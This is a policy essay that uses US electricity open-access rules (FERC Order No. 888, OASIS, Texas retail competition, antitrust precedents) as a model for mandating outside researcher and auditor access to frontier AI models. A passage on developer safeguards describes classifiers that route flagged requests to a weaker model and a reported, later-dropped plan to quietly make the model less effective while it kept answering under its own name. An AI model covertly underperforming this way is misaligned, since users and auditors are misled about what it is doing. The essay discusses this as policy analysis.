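# Open-access network rules as a model for giving safety researchers mandated access to frontier AI

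## What open access means for a network and for an AI model

Open access requires the owner of a network to carry outsiders' traffic on published, non-discriminatory terms. Since 1996, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has required owners of high-voltage power lines in the United States, under Order No. 888, to carry other companies' power on terms comparable to those they give themselves.

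People who study the risks of advanced AI have begun to want similar access to frontier models, the most capable AI models. A few companies hold these models, and each company decides which outsiders may examine its models and how closely. Some researchers have asked the US government to step in. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, records a proposal from Stanford researchers for mandated researcher access that would still require the developer's consent. A drafter who wants a firmer mandate could look to electricity, where regulators have decades of practice in requiring private owners to open their property to others on equal terms. How far that practice helps with AI depends on how a model differs from a power network and on who wants access.

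### The power system

Power plants generate electricity, and transmission lines carry it over long distances at high voltage, which reduces the power lost along the way. Transformers then lower the voltage, and distribution lines carry the power the short remaining distance to homes, typically at 120 volts in the US, according to the Environmental Protection Agency. The final stage is retail sale, which consists of contracts and billing. In many places the local utility handles every stage. In others, including most of Texas, separate retailers that own no wires compete for customers.

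*Electricity 101* (2020), a primer from the research institute Resources for the Future, compares the grid to a pool into which several people pour water. Once the water mixes, nobody can tell whose is whose. So a retailer that buys from a distant plant never receives that plant's own electricity. It needs the right to have power put in at one point and to take power out at another. The owner of the wires sells this transmission service, and the same service suits any customer.

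The American grid has hundreds of thousands of miles of high-voltage line and millions of miles of low-voltage line, according to *Electricity in the US* from the EIA, the government's energy statistics agency. A newcomer would have to build a parallel network down the same streets to reach the same customers independently, and most of the money would be wasted on duplicating existing lines.

Economists call a service like this a natural monopoly, meaning that one supplier can provide it more cheaply than two or more could. Write C(q) for the cost of supplying a quantity q, and let a and b be the quantities that two separate firms would supply. The condition is

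C(a + b) < C(a) + C(b)

Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, states the condition for natural monopoly for any number of firms and requires it to hold over the whole range of market demand. In the simplest case, a firm pays a fixed cost F however little it carries and a constant cost c for each unit, so C(q) = F + cq. Suppose a line costs $100 million a year to own and $5 for each megawatt-hour it carries. One company carrying 10 million megawatt-hours a year spends $150 million, or $15 for each. If two companies build a line each and carry 6 million and 4 million, they spend $130 million and $120 million. Together they spend $250 million, or $25 for each megawatt-hour, because the second line adds $100 million in fixed costs.

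The cost of carrying one more megawatt-hour in this example stays at $5 throughout. Some definitions of natural monopoly require marginal cost to fall, but Joskow says they are wrong. He also shows that a market can stop being a natural monopoly. If a single supplier's costs start to rise steeply as it grows, two suppliers become cheaper than one once demand is high enough. Whether a market is a natural monopoly therefore depends on both the technology and the demand for it, and somebody has to check again when either changes.

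It also has to be checked for each stage separately. Until the late 1960s, bigger power plants kept lowering the cost of generation, which made a single local generator look sensible, but then the savings ran out. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Electricity Transmission Access* (1991) described transmission as having the characteristics of a natural monopoly and generation as a business in which competition was a real alternative. By then new companies were building plants, but they needed to use other companies' lines to sell their electricity.

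### Why an owner that also sells power treats rivals badly

The owner of a transmission line was usually a competitor of the companies that needed to use it. Most owners were vertically integrated, meaning they also generated and sold power. In *Transmission Access Policy Study Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2000), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld nearly all of Order No. 888. The decision repeats FERC's count from 1995, which found that about 137 of the roughly 328 utilities, marketers and generators that needed transmission owned or controlled it. The other 190 or so had to request access from an owner.

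A town might buy its power in bulk from the local utility at $60 a megawatt-hour when a new generator two counties away offers the same power for $45. The generator can reach the town only over the utility's lines. If the utility carries the rival's power, it earns a carriage fee but loses the sale, and it still has its own plant to pay for. It can keep the customer by refusing to carry it. Because it controls the lines, it can also carry the rival's power on worse terms than its own, as Justice Stevens wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2002). FERC argued, and the D.C. Circuit accepted, that a firm in this position maximises profit like any other, and does so by keeping rivals off its lines.

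The utilities argued against wider access. They told the Department of Energy that they already carried a good deal of outside power, that their customers could generate their own or use less, and that more access would strain the system and risk blackouts. The department took the last point seriously, but concluded that wider access for wholesale buyers and sellers was safe as long as it grew no faster than the control systems could handle and the control centres stayed in charge. An owner's objection can be both self-serving and technically sound, so a regulator has to work out how much of it to accept.

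### What a developer holds

An AI model consists of its weights, the trained numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, so outsiders can download the model and do what they like with it. Mandated access matters for closed models, whose weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents. Outsiders reach a closed model through an endpoint, the network address where those servers accept requests and return answers.

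Developers place safeguards, namely refusals, filters and monitoring, between the request and the model's answer to prevent harmful use. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) therefore distinguish the model from the system in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported report from the defence institute RUSI. The model is the trained network, and the system is the model together with its interface, its filters and the setting in which people use it, so one model can be part of many systems.

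The distinction matters in practice. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitored its requests, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any they flagged as concerning cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs to copy its abilities). Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies could use it. The current versions, which Anthropic introduced in November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), still share one underlying model.

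An outsider who has an endpoint may therefore not be looking at the model at all. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions, on average, triggered the switch to the weaker model, but testers' questions are not typical. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent evaluators' difficulties with the model, includes a chart that puts the rate at 100 per cent on one benchmark, ProgramBench. Users received a notice when that switch happened. For requests about building frontier AI, Anthropic at first planned a less visible restriction. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a company passage saying that Fable would go on answering under its own name while hidden adjustments made it less effective. Anthropic later revised the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, to replace this with the same open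 switch to an Opus model. Electricity has no close equivalent, because a megawatt-hour does the same work whoever delivers it and a customer can read any shortfall off a meter.

### Three depths of access

Carriage over a network is more or less one service, but access to an AI model can be given at different levels, and the field has settled on names for three of them.

Black-box access lets an outsider send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but the extent of that access varies considerably. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes in this category the ability to read the model's written reasoning, switch off the safety classifiers, and query a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. An auditor with all of these abilities sees far more than a member of the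 public does, though still only inputs and outputs.

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal values. The most useful are perhaps the log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each successive fragment of text. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every thousand attempts. A black-box tester would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A tester with log-probabilities can directly calculate how likely the model is to produce that answer's wording.

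White-box access gives an outsider full use of a model's internals. They can read the activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it works on a request, and alter them to see what changes. They can also retrain the model towards a goal they choose, for instance to find out whether a dangerous ability that seems absent is only suppressed.

Researchers define grey-box and white-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues classify simple retraining on an outsider's own data as grey-box and reserve white-box for retraining with full control over the method. They also note that a developer can offer white-box methods through an endpoint, so that the weights never leave its servers. Hurel and colleagues count the weights, the training data and the development documents as part of white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes the weights but puts training data, source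 code and internal test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. A statute that promised "white-box access" without defining it would leave the parties to argue over whether an auditor may hold a copy of the weights, which developers fear losing most. The section on the developer's duties discusses what a rule should specify instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that third parties now mostly have black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

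### Who is asking

The outsiders who want access to frontier models fall into three groups, and only the first has a counterpart in Order No. 888.

This first group is commercial. An application builder, such as a company that sells a legal research tool, sends its customers' questions to a developer's endpoint and charges for a product built on the answers. Often the developer sells a competing product, which puts it in much the same position as a utility that owns both power lines and power plants. Rival developers also belong in this group, though developers are less willing to serve them. Anthropic's terms of service forbid using Claude to develop competing models. The group resembles the customers that open-access rules serve in electricity. *Whither Order No. 888?* (Moot, 2005) describes the order's purpose as putting competitors on the same footing as the integrated utilities. The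 D.C. Circuit lists other utilities, municipalities, cooperatives, independent producers and power marketers as entitled to service, all of them buyers or sellers of wholesale power.

The second group is auditors, independent bodies that assess a developer or a model and report a judgement, usually under a contract or a law. Hurel and colleagues name several organisations that do this kind of work, including METR, which measures models' ability to carry out substantial tasks alone, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals. An auditor may confirm that the developer's own tests were sound, test the same claims with different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks, but it sells nothing to the developer's customers.

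Safety researchers are the third group. They study the risks of models without a mandate to certify anything, and their access at present is modest. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) describes an Anthropic programme that gives them $1,000 of credit, sometimes more, for the company's programming interface under its standard usage policies. It also records that one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, received access like an employee's. This wide range partly reflects real differences in need. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, which combined a literature review with interviews of AI researchers, found that the access required varied greatly between research areas.

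Some researchers want to study a model, while others want to use it for their own work, and this difference matters more than their choice of field. The second demand is newer, and its fullest statement is *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The concern is that developers' staff will work with better models than anyone outside can get, and that the gap will matter more as models take over more of the research. *Third-party model access*, a companion page that Cleo Nardo last edited in July 2026, uses the term "model access parity" for a state in which the gap between insiders and chosen outsiders is small. To illustrate the effect of a delay, the post cites a forecast in which the best internal model of February 2029 speeds up software research 84-fold, while a model three months older speeds it up 9-fold. According to the post, these projections probably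 overstate the gap, since outsiders tend to work on problems where AI helps less, but the argument does not depend on the exact figures.

Researchers who use a model and researchers who study one need different services. A researcher who uses a model wants high-volume access to the newest one, at an affordable price and without constant refusals, and may never need to see its activations. A researcher who studies a model wants access to its internals and the freedom to retrain it. Replication also requires old versions to stay available after the developer releases new ones, as Charnock and colleagues point out. The same person may want both kinds of access. Among researchers and auditors, the one who uses the model comes closest to an ordinary customer of the grid. The post leaves "trailing labs", the developer's weaker competitors, off its list of outsiders who deserve access, which is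 a little odd because FERC's rules were meant for weaker competitors.

An electricity retailer needs the wires to reach its customers, and so long as the power arrives, it has no reason to care what the transformers look like inside. Auditors and researchers who study AI models want to inspect the model itself, which FERC's duty to carry power was not designed to allow. This difference will come up at every step of drafting a similar rule for AI, from the reason for compelling access to the security conditions.

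## How the US electricity access rules work

### Orders for one customer at a time

Before FERC adopted a general access rule, it had the power to order individual utilities to carry another company's electricity. Congress granted this power in 1978, in section 211 of the Federal Power Act, but only where the order would reasonably preserve existing competitive relationships. Newcomers usually wanted carriage in order to disrupt those relationships, so the power was almost useless. FERC's *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-Discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities* (1996), the published text of Order No. 888, records only one order under the original section, which carried out a settlement.

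The Energy Policy Act of 1992 widened FERC's power to order carriage by letting any electric utility, and anyone else who generated electricity for resale, apply for an order against a particular owner of lines. An owner that turned down a good-faith request had to explain in writing its proposed price and terms and any physical constraints on carrying the electricity. By April 1996, FERC had received 28 applications and acted on 14, ordering carriage in 12 of them.

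One of those cases, brought by the Florida Municipal Power Agency against Florida Power & Light, also improved the service that outsiders could get. Owners had sold some point-to-point service, in which a customer reserves a fixed amount of capacity between named entry and exit points. A utility runs its own system more flexibly, treating all its plants and customers as one pool and changing the mix from moment to moment. FERC ordered Florida Power & Light to provide network service, which gives an outsider similar flexibility without a separate charge for each pairing of plant and customer.

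Even so, FERC concluded that individual orders could not open the grid. An applicant had to litigate while the owner was already using its lines, and most of the competition was for short-term sales. A coalition of power marketers told FERC that a deal was lost well before anyone could rule on a complaint, and that nearly all owners cut off communication with anyone who challenged their terms.

The Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, drew the opposite conclusion from the same record. It argued that disputes must be rare because only 19 applications had reached FERC in three years. A low count is consistent with either conclusion, because customers who expect to lose the deal or suffer for complaining do not apply. A complaint procedure for AI access would produce the same ambiguity, because researchers who depend on the goodwill of a few developers have good reason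 to keep quiet.

### The case for a general rule

Sections 205 and 206 of the Federal Power Act already forbade undue discrimination in interstate transmission and required FERC to correct it. FERC had to find that the discrimination was industry-wide before it could act against every transmission owner at once.

Some of the examples it collected concerned price. A Wisconsin buyer would pay the local utility $843,840 a year for transmission if it also bought the utility's power, but $1,774,224 if it supplied the same customers with a competitor's power. Others involved delay. Pacific Gas and Electric persuaded the owners of a new line to end it short of the planned terminus by promising in 1989 to carry their power the rest of the way. It then spent four years filing substitutes for what it had promised. In another case, a marketer had to reveal commercially sensitive information when it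 asked for transmission. The utility worked out who the buyer was and bought up the capacity the marketer needed to reach that buyer.

Much of this evidence was thin. FERC acknowledged that many of the examples named no utility and that many were unproven allegations. It still found them credible, partly because gas pipelines had behaved similarly and partly because customers feared retaliation. Its main argument was that the owners had an incentive to discriminate. Quoting a court ruling on gas pipelines, it argued that an agency needs no experiment to predict "that an unsupported stone will fall". Moot, who was FERC's general counsel when his article appeared, notes that the agency did not study discrimination empirically before adopting the order.

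FERC also had to explain why it had earlier approved some of the offending terms. It answered that the meaning of "undue" changes with the industry. When each utility supplied everything in its own territory, there was little competition for the terms to restrict. Once independent generators could offer cheaper power, the same terms kept customers from buying it. FERC estimated that open access would save $3.8 billion to $5.4 billion a year.

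### The standard tariff

Order No. 888 required about 166 utilities to file a tariff, the public document that sets out a regulated service, its price and conditions. FERC wrote the non-price terms and attached them to the order as a model tariff, which left room for regional practice. Each utility proposed its own rates for FERC to review. FindLaw's *FERC Reaffirms and Clarifies Groundbreaking Rules on Open Access Transmission*, a summary of the 1997 rehearing order, reports that within ten months all 166 had filed the model tariff or asked for a waiver. FERC had allowed only a few minor variations.

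FERC preferred a tariff to negotiated contracts for two reasons. An owner that can sign different agreements with similar customers can discriminate between them. Bargaining also takes outsiders time, while the owner can use its own lines without bargaining.

The tariff requires the owner to sell both point-to-point and network service. It also lists six ancillary services that keep the grid stable while power moves across it: scheduling and dispatch, voltage control, frequency regulation, correction of imbalances between what a customer puts in and takes out, and two kinds of reserve. The right to send power over the lines has little value without these services. One complaint to FERC concerned Texas utilities that refused to provide ancillary services to a marketer, after which one of the utilities won the contract without offering the lowest price.

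An owner must offer any transmission service it is reasonably capable of providing, including one it does not currently use. FERC reasoned that the owner could start using such a service whenever it became convenient, so what it must offer should not be limited to what it uses now. A customer who wants something outside the tariff has to negotiate for it.

The tariff is open to American and foreign wholesale buyers and sellers, but not to brokers, who arrange sales without owning the electricity. Customers don't have to show that their purpose is worthy, but they must follow prudent utility practice and cover the network's owner against third-party claims arising from the service, unless the owner was negligent or intentionally did wrong.

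The tariff also sets priorities for when the lines are full. An owner may reserve capacity for growth it reasonably forecasts in its existing customers' demand, but according to FindLaw it must publish the amount and let others use that capacity in the meantime.

### Comparability

A tariff can still offer every outsider the same poor service. Discrimination cases traditionally allowed this because they compared one outside customer with another. FERC changed the comparison in 1994, in a case about American Electric Power. The company had offered outsiders point-to-point service for a minimum of one month, and FERC at first accepted the limit because the offer was voluntary. On rehearing, it adopted the rule of comparability, under which an open-access tariff should give outsiders the same or comparable access, on the same or comparable terms, as the owner has for its own uses of the system.

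FERC began requiring open access case by case, before it issued a general order. Utilities that owned transmission lines had to offer comparable service before FERC would let them sell power at market prices or approve their mergers. By April 1996, FERC counted 106 owners with some form of open-access tariff, though none yet met the standard of Order No. 888. So a regulator that controls something companies want can obtain a good deal of access without a general mandate. But the terms will vary, and companies that want nothing from the regulator can refuse.

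### Functional unbundling

Comparability needs something to compare. An integrated utility did not buy transmission from anyone, so it had no bill to set beside an outsider's. Functional unbundling supplies one. The owner keeps both businesses but runs and prices the network separately, which involves three duties:

- The owner takes transmission for its own new wholesale sales and purchases under the same tariff as everyone else.
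- It states separate rates for wholesale generation, transmission and ancillary services.
- When it buys or sells power, it relies on the same electronic network as its customers for information about the lines.

Suppose a utility sells a neighbouring town 100 megawatts for a full day, or 2,400 megawatt-hours, at $45 per megawatt-hour, for a total of $108,000. Its tariff charges $120 a day for each megawatt of transmission capacity, so the utility must enter $12,000 of the sale in its accounts as transmission and the other $96,000, or $40 per megawatt-hour, as energy. A rival generator that reserves the same capacity also pays $12,000, so it can undercut the utility if it can sell its power for less than $40 per megawatt-hour.

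The arrangement is weaker on price. The rival pays its $12,000 to another company, while the utility's payment stays within the utility, so a high transmission rate hurts the rival and costs the utility nothing overall. FERC expected owners to file fair terms because the same terms would apply to them. That works better for conditions such as notice periods, which also inconvenience the owner's sales staff, than for price, so regulators still have to review the rate itself.

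The duties also left out a large part of the business. They covered new wholesale transactions, and FERC did not cancel existing contracts across the board. According to FindLaw, the rehearing order confirmed that an owner need not use its own tariff when it sells retail customers power and its delivery as a single package.

Several commenters wanted FERC to go further and make utilities sell either their lines or their plants. The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice suggested that utilities keep their lines but have an independent operator run them. The agencies expected this to be more effective than functional unbundling and cheaper than a forced sale. FERC chose functional unbundling, the least intrusive option, and promised to reconsider if it failed. It kept to that choice in its rehearing order, Order No. 888-A (FERC, 1997), but by 1999 it had decided that functional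 unbundling was not enough.

### Equal information and separate staff

An owner's sales staff could still gain an unfair advantage if a colleague in the control room told them that a line would soon have room, because they could sell power across it before competitors knew. To prevent this, FERC issued Order No. 889, *Open Access Same-Time Information System* (1996), on the same day as Order No. 888. It required every owner to run or join a public system on the internet, known as OASIS, by 1 November 1996. Owners use it to post their available capacity, services and prices, as well as requests for service and their responses.

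FERC first called the system a "Real-Time Information Network" but dropped the name because most postings would not appear in real time. The rule guarantees that outsiders learn about the lines at the same moment as the owner's sales staff, even if the information is already some hours old. The 1997 rehearing order extended this guarantee to discounts. According to FindLaw, an owner may offer a discount only through OASIS and must post the details immediately, so that others can claim it on the same path.

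Order No. 889 also requires employees who operate the transmission system to work separately from those who buy and sell wholesale power, and standards of conduct limit what the two groups may tell each other. In an emergency that threatens reliability, operators may take whatever steps keep the system running, but they must report any departure from the standards within 24 hours. This is a useful model for a safety exception because the operator can act first and others can check the reason afterwards.

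None of this was especially expensive. FERC estimated that it would cost 140 organisations an average of $189,750 a year each, and expected about four of them to share each site.

### Reciprocity

Much of the grid was outside FERC's authority. Municipal utilities, federal power agencies and many cooperatives own lines but are not subject to sections 205 and 206, so FERC could not order them to file tariffs. Without another rule, they could have used other utilities' lines while keeping their own closed.

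Under the standard tariff, a utility that takes transmission service from an owner must offer that owner comparable service in return. A city utility cannot avoid this reciprocity condition by having a marketer arrange the transmission, but the condition does not apply if the city takes no service under the tariff.

A utility outside FERC's authority can also submit its own tariff for review in advance, under FERC's voluntary "safe harbor" procedure. If the tariff's terms match or improve on the standard ones, owners under FERC's authority must serve the utility. By March 1997, five utilities had submitted reciprocal tariffs and 20 had asked for waivers, according to FindLaw.

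Reciprocity lets a regulator influence companies it has no authority over, including foreign ones, if they want the access the rule offers. It could matter for AI if rival developers were among those seeking access. It would have no effect on auditors or academics, who have no frontier models to open in return.

### Stranded costs

Owners also risked losing money under open access. Utilities had built plants and signed long fuel contracts expecting their customers to stay. If a town leaves for a cheaper supplier, the utility may have to sell the freed power for less than the town was paying. FERC calls this loss a stranded cost. In 1997 FERC described the costs of the transition as the most contentious issue on rehearing.

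FERC let utilities recover these costs from the departing customer through an exit fee or a surcharge on transmission, if the costs were legitimate, prudent and verifiable. For wholesale contracts signed on or before 11 July 1994, the date of FERC's first proposal on the subject, the utility must also show that it reasonably expected to go on serving the customer. Under later contracts, it can recover only what the contract provides. Utilities cannot recover ordinary competitive losses, such as those from a factory closing or generating its own power.

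The charge depends on the revenue the utility loses:

S = (R − M) × L

R is the customer's yearly payment for power, excluding transmission. M is the yearly market value of the power the utility can now sell elsewhere, and L is the number of years the utility could reasonably have expected to keep the customer.

If a town uses 100,000 megawatt-hours a year and pays the local utility $60 for each, including $5 for transmission, R is $5.5 million. If the market price is $45, M is $4.5 million. If the utility could have expected to keep the town for three more years, the town owes $3 million when it leaves. At the market price, its new supply costs $50 a megawatt-hour including transmission, which saves it $1 million a year. The town therefore needs three years to recover the charge, or less if it finds power below the market price.

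In exchange, FERC let customers with old contracts ask it to shorten or end them, and the utility had to bring its claim for stranded costs in the same case. The compromise let customers leave sooner without passing the whole cost of their departure to those who stayed.

### Retail competition in Texas

Order No. 888 does not let households choose their electricity supplier. The Federal Power Act bars FERC from ordering transmission directly to a final consumer or approving a sham wholesale deal with the same effect. The federal tariff can cover a retail customer's transmission only if a state requires retail access or the utility offers it voluntarily. In 1996 FERC listed 12 states, not including Texas, with retail access proposals, legislation or pilot programmes under way.

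Texas passed its own statute, Senate Bill 7, in 1999, and the retail rules are in chapter 39 of the state's Utilities Code. Texas had to write more of the framework itself than most states did, because its main grid lies within its borders and largely outside FERC's authority over rates. The Public Utility Commission of Texas regulates the wires, and ERCOT operates the grid.

Chapter 39 required each investor-owned utility to split by January 2002 into a power generator, a company that owns the transmission and distribution wires, and a retailer that sells to customers. The three could remain under a common parent, so Texas went further than functional unbundling but did not force a sale. The wires company remains a regulated monopoly and may not sell electricity. Retail competition opened on 1 January 2002 in most areas that investor-owned utilities served on the ERCOT grid. City utilities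 and cooperatives could choose whether to join.

Suppose a household in Dallas changes retailer. It signs up with the new company, which sends a request to ERCOT. ERCOT keeps the register of which retailer serves which address and notifies the old retailer and the wires company. The wires company reads the meter for the changeover date. That reading closes the old account and opens the new one. The wires stay the same, and the household's power is not interrupted.

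From then on the new retailer bills the household, and the wires company bills the retailer for delivery. If the household uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours in a month and the retailer charges 15 cents for each, the bill is $150. If delivery costs $5 a month plus 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, the retailer pays the wires company $55 and has $95 left to buy the power, run its business and make a profit. The old retailer charged 17 cents, or $170, but paid the same $55 for delivery, so the wires company earns the same amount whichever retailer the household chooses.

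The wires company must serve competing retailers on terms comparable to those it gives its own affiliates. It may not refuse to switch a customer because it prefers the old retailer, charge the new retailer a higher delivery rate, or restore power to the new retailer's customers last after a storm. It can still disconnect a house with dangerous wiring, whoever the retailer is. The state commission, not the wires company, certifies the retailers that may enter the market. If a rule admitted only qualified AI auditors, it would be at least as important to keep the AI developer from deciding who qualifies.

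Both regimes remain in force in 2026. FERC revised the standard tariff in 2007 but kept the comparability requirement, and independent operators now administer the tariff in many regions. The Texas cities of Austin and San Antonio still have city utilities without retail competition, while Lubbock opened its territory to competing retailers in 2024.

### The parts of the template

A drafter who wanted to copy these rules would need eight parts:

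1. A reason to compel access. In electricity, the owner of a natural monopoly also competes with the companies that need it.
2. A legal power. FERC relied on its duty to remedy undue discrimination, and Texas passed a new statute for retail access.
3. A defined service. The tariff names the kinds of transmission and the ancillary services, and comparability sets their quality.
4. Eligible customers. Wholesale buyers and sellers qualify under the federal tariff, while Texas retailers need a certificate.
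5. A price. Owners publish a rate that a regulator has reviewed, and their own wholesale business pays it too.
6. A capacity rule. It settles who gets service when the network is full and how much the owner may hold back.
7. A safety exception. Operators may protect the system in an emergency, but they have to report what they did.
8. Enforcement. Public records and separate staff make unequal treatment easier to see, anyone may complain, and FERC can open an investigation itself.

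## Finding a reason to compel access: does the monopoly argument apply?

FERC made owners of power lines open them to rivals because building a second set would have been wasteful and the owners had a motive to shut rivals out. Anyone drafting a similar rule for frontier models has to check whether both conditions hold there. They might hold for companies that build products on a model but not for auditors who want to examine it.

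### The case for a natural monopoly

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) applies the monopoly argument to these models. A developer pays for chips, data and engineers before it has any customers. By one estimate the paper cites, training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Answering one more question then costs very little, so the average cost falls as use grows. The same model can plan a holiday or find errors in computer code, which spreads the training cost over many industries. Vipra and Korinek note that a single producer would be best on cost alone, because competing companies each pay to train similar models.

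They limit the argument to the most capable models and expect intense competition among less capable ones. They also concede that the market may be large enough for more than one leader.

We can use the cost formula for a power line, C(q) = F + cq, to see how much that concession matters. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion (F) and serving customers costs $2 per unit of a million words (c). If customers want 500 million units a year, each unit costs $4 with one developer and $8 with three that each train a model. If they want 5 billion units, the costs are $2.20 and $2.60. One developer is cheaper in both cases, so both markets meet the definition of a natural monopoly. But in the larger market three developers cost only 18 per cent more than one, and customers may gain more than that from having a choice.

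However, training costs keep rising as developers spend more to stay at the frontier, whereas a power line of a given capacity has a fairly predictable cost. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power used to train large models doubles roughly every ten months. If the training cost in the example rose tenfold along with demand, one developer would again need $4 a unit and three would need $8.

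Theory alone therefore does not settle how many developers the market can support. *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* uses the telephone industry as evidence. Lawrence, who was policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, wrote the essay for a March 2024 symposium. Mobile networks also cost billions to build and little to use, yet the United States had three large ones and several smaller ones. Lawrence expected generative AI to support several competitors too. He credited routine improvements in phone networks to competition between their owners rather than to rules that made them share.

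### The market in 2026

So far the market has developed much as Lawrence expected. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, cites estimates that Anthropic had 40 per cent of business spending on access to models, OpenAI 27, Google 21 and Meta 8. OpenAI had half at the end of 2023. The figures come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the closed ones, and the price of a given level of performance has been falling fast.

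The frontier AI market is concentrated, but it is hard to call it a monopoly. An AI developer lost half its market share in two years to companies that had built better models, which never happened to the owner of a transmission line.

Ramzanali and Rajan reply that changes of leadership can produce a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has a monopolist's position for the months after a major release. They add that small advantages build up quickly when the technology is moving fast, and that one company's lead might become permanent if models become better than people at improving models. OpenAI's loss of market share is evidence against compounding early advantages, at least so far. The reply is stronger about the short term, since a start-up that loses its supplier for six months may go out of business before it can buy from the next leader.

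If lawmakers justified mandated access on the grounds of natural monopoly, any developer could cite these market shares to challenge the statute. Even if the monopoly finding survived, it would need regular review as the market changed.

### Neutrality for application builders

The second half of FERC's reasoning, the owner's motive to discriminate, fits the AI market better. The usual example is Windsurf, a coding tool whose users could choose among models from several developers, and many of them used Anthropic's Claude. In spring 2025 the press reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, though the sale never closed. After the reports, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models. A spokesperson said Anthropic was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships", and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it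 would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also had its own coding tool, Claude Code.

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a draft law against such conduct. It would forbid unjust or unreasonable discrimination among "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, reliability, usage limits and available model versions. A developer could still sell different tiers of service, but it could not favour companies it owns or has invested in when computing power is short, charge customers for switching to another model, or use an application builder's confidential business data to compete with that builder. It would also have to publish its prices and its policies on quality and refusal of service. The core wording comes from the Communications Act of 1934, which governed the old telephone monopoly.

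Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) make the same case in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, an article for the Brookings Institution. Wheeler is a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator. They report that nine in ten companies in one class at the start-up programme Y Combinator were building on AI from the ground up, and nearly all of these depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

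Sceptics answer that a market leader that treats its customers badly will lose them when a better model appears. Windsurf's case gives them some support, because it now offers more than 20 models. But having other models did not fully protect it, since some users left for competing tools when Claude became harder to get. The European Commission recently decided not to extend its Digital Markets Act, which already restricts self-preferencing by large platforms, to generative AI services. The Vanderbilt draft is also weakened by its scope, which covers anyone who offers a foundation model, regardless of size or market share, so a small newcomer would have the same duties as Google.

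An auditor would gain little from this draft. It would help an auditor who buys ordinary access and finds that the developer has slowed it down. But an auditor who asks for a version without safeguards is not similarly situated to any paying customer, and an unreleased model is not yet on offer. The draft also lets a developer act against malicious activity and security incidents, and a safety tester's attempts to make a model misbehave look much like both.

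### The antitrust route

Antitrust law might compel access without a new statute. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolisation, generally lets a company refuse to deal with others, including competitors, but there are exceptions, which began with railways. *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy* (Guggenberger, 2021) describes how a group of railway companies gained control of every crossing over the Mississippi at St. Louis by acquiring two bridges and a ferry company. The government wanted to break up the group, but in *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court instead ordered its members to give other railways equal use of the crossings, and threatened to dissolve the group if they did not.

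The next important case concerned Otter Tail Power, which sold electricity to households in 465 of the 510 towns in its area under franchises that lasted ten to twenty years. When the franchises in Elbow Lake, Minnesota, and Hankinson, North Dakota, ran out, both towns voted to run their own systems. Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power from other suppliers. Elbow Lake built its own generating plant, while Hankinson gave up and renewed the franchise.

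In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), more than twenty years before Order No. 888, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the company to sell and carry power. The justices disagreed about what Congress had intended in 1935, when it considered making utilities carry anyone's power and dropped the idea. The majority reasoned that if Congress had left the matter to voluntary business dealings, antitrust law applied to them as it did to any others. Justice Stewart, dissenting, thought Congress had chosen not to impose such a duty and that courts should leave the industry to its regulator.

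Lower courts turned these decisions into the essential facilities doctrine. An essential facility is a monopolist's asset that rivals cannot reasonably duplicate and need in order to compete. The standard test comes from the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983). MCI was building a long-distance telephone network and needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers. Guggenberger sets out the four things such a claimant has to prove:

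1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor its use.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI won access to AT&T's local lines but not to its lines between cities. The Seventh Circuit found no proof that MCI could not duplicate the intercity lines, since building such lines was MCI's main business. An AI developer that demanded access to a competitor's model would lose for the same reason, since its main business is building models.

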